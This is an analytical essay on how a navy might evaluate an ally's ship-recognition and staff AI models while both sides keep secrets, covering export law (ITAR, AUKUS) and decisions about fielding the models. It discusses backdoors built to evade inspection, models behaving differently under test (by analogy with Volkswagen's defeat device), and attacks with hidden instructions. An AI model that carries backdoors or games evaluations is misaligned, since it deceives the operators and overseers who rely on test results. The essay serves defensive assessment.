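### What the navy's tests reveal

Showing the supplier the test images can also reveal the navy's secrets. If 300 of its 5,000 test images show one class of corvette in one strait at night, a supplier who sees them learns which vessel the navy worries about, where it looks and how well its sensors work in the dark.

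Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this conflict a formal definition. For the model's owner M and the evaluator E, let P be what each wants to keep private and R what each needs from the other. The two have a mutual privacy problem if both of these overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The ally hides its training images, and the navy wants to see them. The ally has no direct need for the navy's test images, but it may want to watch the navy's queries, which contain those images, because that is the easiest way to get proof that the navy is not copying the model or mishandling secrets.

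Bucknall and colleagues argue that current practice neglects the evaluator's need for secrecy. Evaluators usually access a model through the developer's own connection. Some developers promise not to keep certain customers' queries, but it is unclear whether evaluators could verify this. The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set, to keep their fully private set from leaking.

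Secrecy about the method matters as well. Volkswagen's cars detected the official American emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and adjusted their pollution controls to pass. A supplier that runs the staff model for the navy would not need to detect tests this way, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

One objection to hiding the tests from the developer is that developers know their models best and could help evaluators find more. After one outside audit, Anthropic said it could have made the audit more successful had it known more about the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can offer more information about the model without seeing the tests. The navy could also finish its private tests first, then show the ally a few failures and ask for an explanation.

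The paper argues its case without an experiment, and its solutions are mostly undeveloped. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets, but both would have to trust it. That trust could be misplaced, as Coe and Vaynman warn, because the CIA reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. Protected hardware is promising, but an early demonstration still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

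If the navy must send images to the ally, a simpler first step is to hide the corvettes among nine other classes it cares less about, with equal numbers of each. The ally would then have only a one-in-ten chance of guessing which class matters, but the navy would have to collect ten times as many images.

### What the law allows an ally to release

Even an ally willing to share its model may need permission to do so. Under rules like Britain's, a model trained on classified images must be classified at least as highly as the images, so releasing it requires a government decision. American suppliers must also comply with the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control exports of military equipment, software and know-how.

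According to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, ITAR's "technical data" covers information required to design, produce, operate or repair military equipment, but excludes software, which is defined separately. Giving technical data to a foreigner counts as a defence service even inside the United States. A Norwegian inspector would therefore need authorisation to read controlled training records in Virginia, even if no file left the building.

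ITAR's definitions don't settle whether a model's weights and training data count as technical data, which Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026) calls a complex question. Weights resemble software because a computer loads them, but they also resemble technical data because they contain the results of the design work. Suppliers should ask for an official ruling before negotiations go far, and assume in the meantime that ITAR covers weights made for a weapon.

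According to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, an application for a licence to export classified technical data must also include a certificate limiting further transfer and use, signed by the exporter, the foreign recipient, the end user and the foreign government. Involving an independent auditor from a third country would complicate this considerably.

### The AUKUS exemption

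Australia and Britain now face fewer of these obstacles. The State Department introduced a licensing exemption for them in an interim rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024). The final rule, in the Federal Register (2025), lets approved organisations exchange military goods, technical data and services within Australia, Britain and the United States without a licence. More than 700 Australian and British organisations had joined by December 2025. Government departments can also take part, and the exemption can cover classified transfers that meet the relevant criteria.

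The exemption has limits that matter for a model:

- A list of excluded technologies still requires licences. PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions* reports an official estimate that the list rules out about 18 per cent of Australian and British licence requests.
- The main exemption applies only within the three countries' territory. The final rule added a second one for equipment that supports their armed forces. According to DLA Piper (2026), it also leaves out the excluded technologies and has limits on value.
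- Sending the model on to a fourth country needs separate American authorisation. The same applies to products made from technical data received under the exemption.

None of this helps a navy outside AUKUS. Even inside it, the exemption only permits disclosure, so an American supplier can still refuse to show its images.

The staff model may instead fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods with military uses. The American order of June 2026 that cut off access to Anthropic's models relied partly on these regulations. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the order treated remote access as an export. The Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of remote access to cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A January 2025 rule had covered model weights,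 but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

An Anthropic customer challenged the order in court. On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for one of the two models, Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown. The exemption did not settle whether the department has the power to control remote access. If it does, asking a model questions from abroad may require the same permission as receiving a controlled file. Black-box access would then carry no less legal risk than deeper access, even though it reveals far less.

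### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | Which safety questions it helps answer | What the ally discloses | What the navy discloses | What the navy must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's documents | All four, weakly | Summary results, labelling rules, list of parts | Its intended use, if it asks for tailored answers | The supplier's word |
| Tests over the ally's connection | Does it work here? Does it fail tolerably? | Answers, and perhaps enough of them to make a rough copy | Its test questions | That the ally doesn't record the questions or replace the model |
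| Tests of a sealed unit | Does it work here? Does it fail tolerably? | A working device and unlimited answers | Almost nothing | That no rare trigger exists and the unit reports its version honestly |
| Inspection of weights | Has anyone tampered with it? Is it the same model? | The whole model, permanently, and perhaps some training data | Its inspection methods, if the ally supervises | That no backdoor escaped the detectors |
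| Hashes, attestation and proofs | Is it the same model? Did it earn this score? | Agreed facts about the files | A hash of its test set, and sometimes the test program | The chip's maker or the proof software, and the quality of the data |
| Outside evaluator | Has anyone tampered with it? Does it work in the evaluator's conditions? | Data and weights, to the evaluator only | The concerns it asks the evaluator to examine | The evaluator's skill, honesty and security |
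| Joint trials and service records | Does it work here? Does it fail tolerably with a crew? | Its performance, in front of foreigners | Sensor recordings, tactics and patrol areas | That an enemy will not behave very differently |
| Inspection of training data | Did anyone plant images? Does the data cover these waters? | Sensor limits, past operations and gaps in its knowledge | The vessels it searches for | That the archive is complete and nobody altered the weights later |

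The navy can answer the first two questions by testing a sealed unit with a private test set, which requires both sides to give up only a little secrecy. Checking for tampering requires the ally to reveal more, because the useful evidence comes from the model's weights or training data, and even that evidence is inconclusive. The navy should therefore decide how much tampering matters for a particular use before it asks for the weights or data.

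### Should the navy use the ship-recognition model?

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model is worth 10 units to the navy over its life. If an enemy exploits a backdoor, the navy loses 100 units when the model only advises officers and 2,000 when a weapon relies on its labels. The navy should field the model only if:

chance of an exploited backdoor × loss < 10

The risk limit is 10 per cent for advice and 0.5 per cent for the weapon. The model passes for advice and fails for the weapon whether the navy puts the risk at 1 per cent or 5 per cent, so neither decision needs a more precise estimate.

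The evidence from a sealed unit, the supplier's documents and the navy's control of updates are enough for the navy to accept the model for advising watch officers. The navy should limit the model to open water until it has been tested in ice. The ally does not have to disclose its weights or images, nor the navy its test set.

The navy should refuse to use the model in a weapon that tracks contacts on the model's label alone. A clean inspection of the weights might reduce the estimated risk of a backdoor from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which is within the limit, but only if nobody designed the backdoor to evade the inspection. Even then, the navy could not confirm by testing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. Seeing every training image would not help it do so, and the ally would reveal its most sensitive secrets without changing the decision.

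Deeper access is most useful between these cases. If the model suggests targets and an officer must confirm each one independently, the navy should use the model only in conditions it has tested and ask for an outside evaluator to search the training data. The evaluator might find planted images or mislabelled ferries, and the officer's check gives some protection against whatever the evaluator misses.

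### Should the navy use the staff model?

Summarising fuel returns is a low-consequence task because an officer can check the figures against the originals. If the model runs in a sealed unit, the navy can **accept** it after testing its summaries in the navy's own language and attacking it with hidden instructions. If the model runs on the ally's computers, the navy should **restrict** it to documents it would be willing to show the ally, bearing in mind that fuel returns reveal which ships could sail the next day.

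The navy should refuse to use the staff model to propose targets. A slight bias in its advice would be very hard to detect, and even investigators with access to a model's internal activity did badly at finding the best-hidden behaviours. The navy might allow the model to draft orders in a sealed unit if officers check each order against the sources.

That restriction only works if the officers have time. War on the Rocks (2026) cites reports from Gaza that military officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing a target identified by AI. A commander who expects that pace should treat the model as if nobody were checking it. Britain's directive already sets five risk levels for AI systems, and CSIS recommends publishing what counts as adequate assurance at each level. Those criteria could include a minimum checking time.

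### Demanding deeper access

CSIS wants Britain to ask for much more, with defence contracts that specify rights to training data, weights and evaluation data. A neutral third party would hold copies in escrow, and the ministry could recover them if the supplier failed or refused access. Suppliers would also have to disclose the foreign models they built on and the countries where their computers run.

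The proposal is persuasive for the staff model because its supplier is a company, its underlying model may come from elsewhere, and the best time to secure rights is before delivery, in the contract. Escrow would also let the navy keep the model if the company went bankrupt. But escrow doesn't help with safety until someone examines the contents, and a supplier could deposit an incomplete archive.

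Classified images are harder to obtain this way because a company has no authority to release its government's secrets. The escrow holder would need security clearance and probably an export licence. Governments sometimes share such data in return for something else. In August 2026, Ukraine agreed to let Britain train military AI on its battlefield data, and Britain offered support from its AI industry. A navy that wants to see an ally's images could offer its own recordings of northern waters in exchange.

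### Can protected evaluation replace access?

The opposite view is that secure hardware and proofs will soon make disclosure unnecessary. The missile-factory sensor is an encouraging precedent because it made it possible to check something that had seemed to require open access to factories. An enclave could likewise test a secret model on secret images and release a score.

Protected evaluation works for questions that both sides can write down in advance. A search for unknown faults is hard to specify that way, because an inspector often doesn't know what to look for until something looks odd. Bucknall and colleagues similarly argue that checking whether a dataset contains a particular item may be enough for a copyright check, but probably not for a thorough search for harmful content. The navy should use protected evaluation for scores, version checks and agreed counts, and use its bargaining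 power to get one cleared person access to the images.

### Are home-built models the only safe ones?

A state could also avoid the problem by building its own models. War on the Rocks describes British fears of an American "kill switch" and France's pursuit of its own AI and cloud computing, even if the resulting systems are less capable. Crypto AG shows that such distrust of foreign suppliers is not irrational. Khlaaf and colleagues also suggest that militaries may have to keep their AI separate from commercial general-purpose models, which add ways to attack it.

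But a home-built model can be worse at its job. The ally's ship-recognition model misses 5 per cent of warships. Suppose the navy's own model, trained on far fewer images, misses 20 per cent. With 120 warship contacts a year, that is 24 misses against 6. If a backdoor in the ally's model would hide all 120, the home-built model gives fewer expected misses only when the chance of a backdoor, p, satisfies:

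6 × (1 − p) + 120 × p > 24

That requires p to be above about 16 per cent. But an enemy would choose when to use a backdoor, so those misses would come at the worst time. If each one matters ten times as much as an ordinary miss, the threshold falls to about 1.5 per cent, which is well within the range of risks a cautious navy might consider.

The case for building at home is therefore much stronger for weapons than for advice. It also depends on having enough data and skilled people. A developer who starts from a public network or buys labelled images must still trust outsiders. For routine patrols, the navy would probably do better with the ally's model and a simpler backup of its own.
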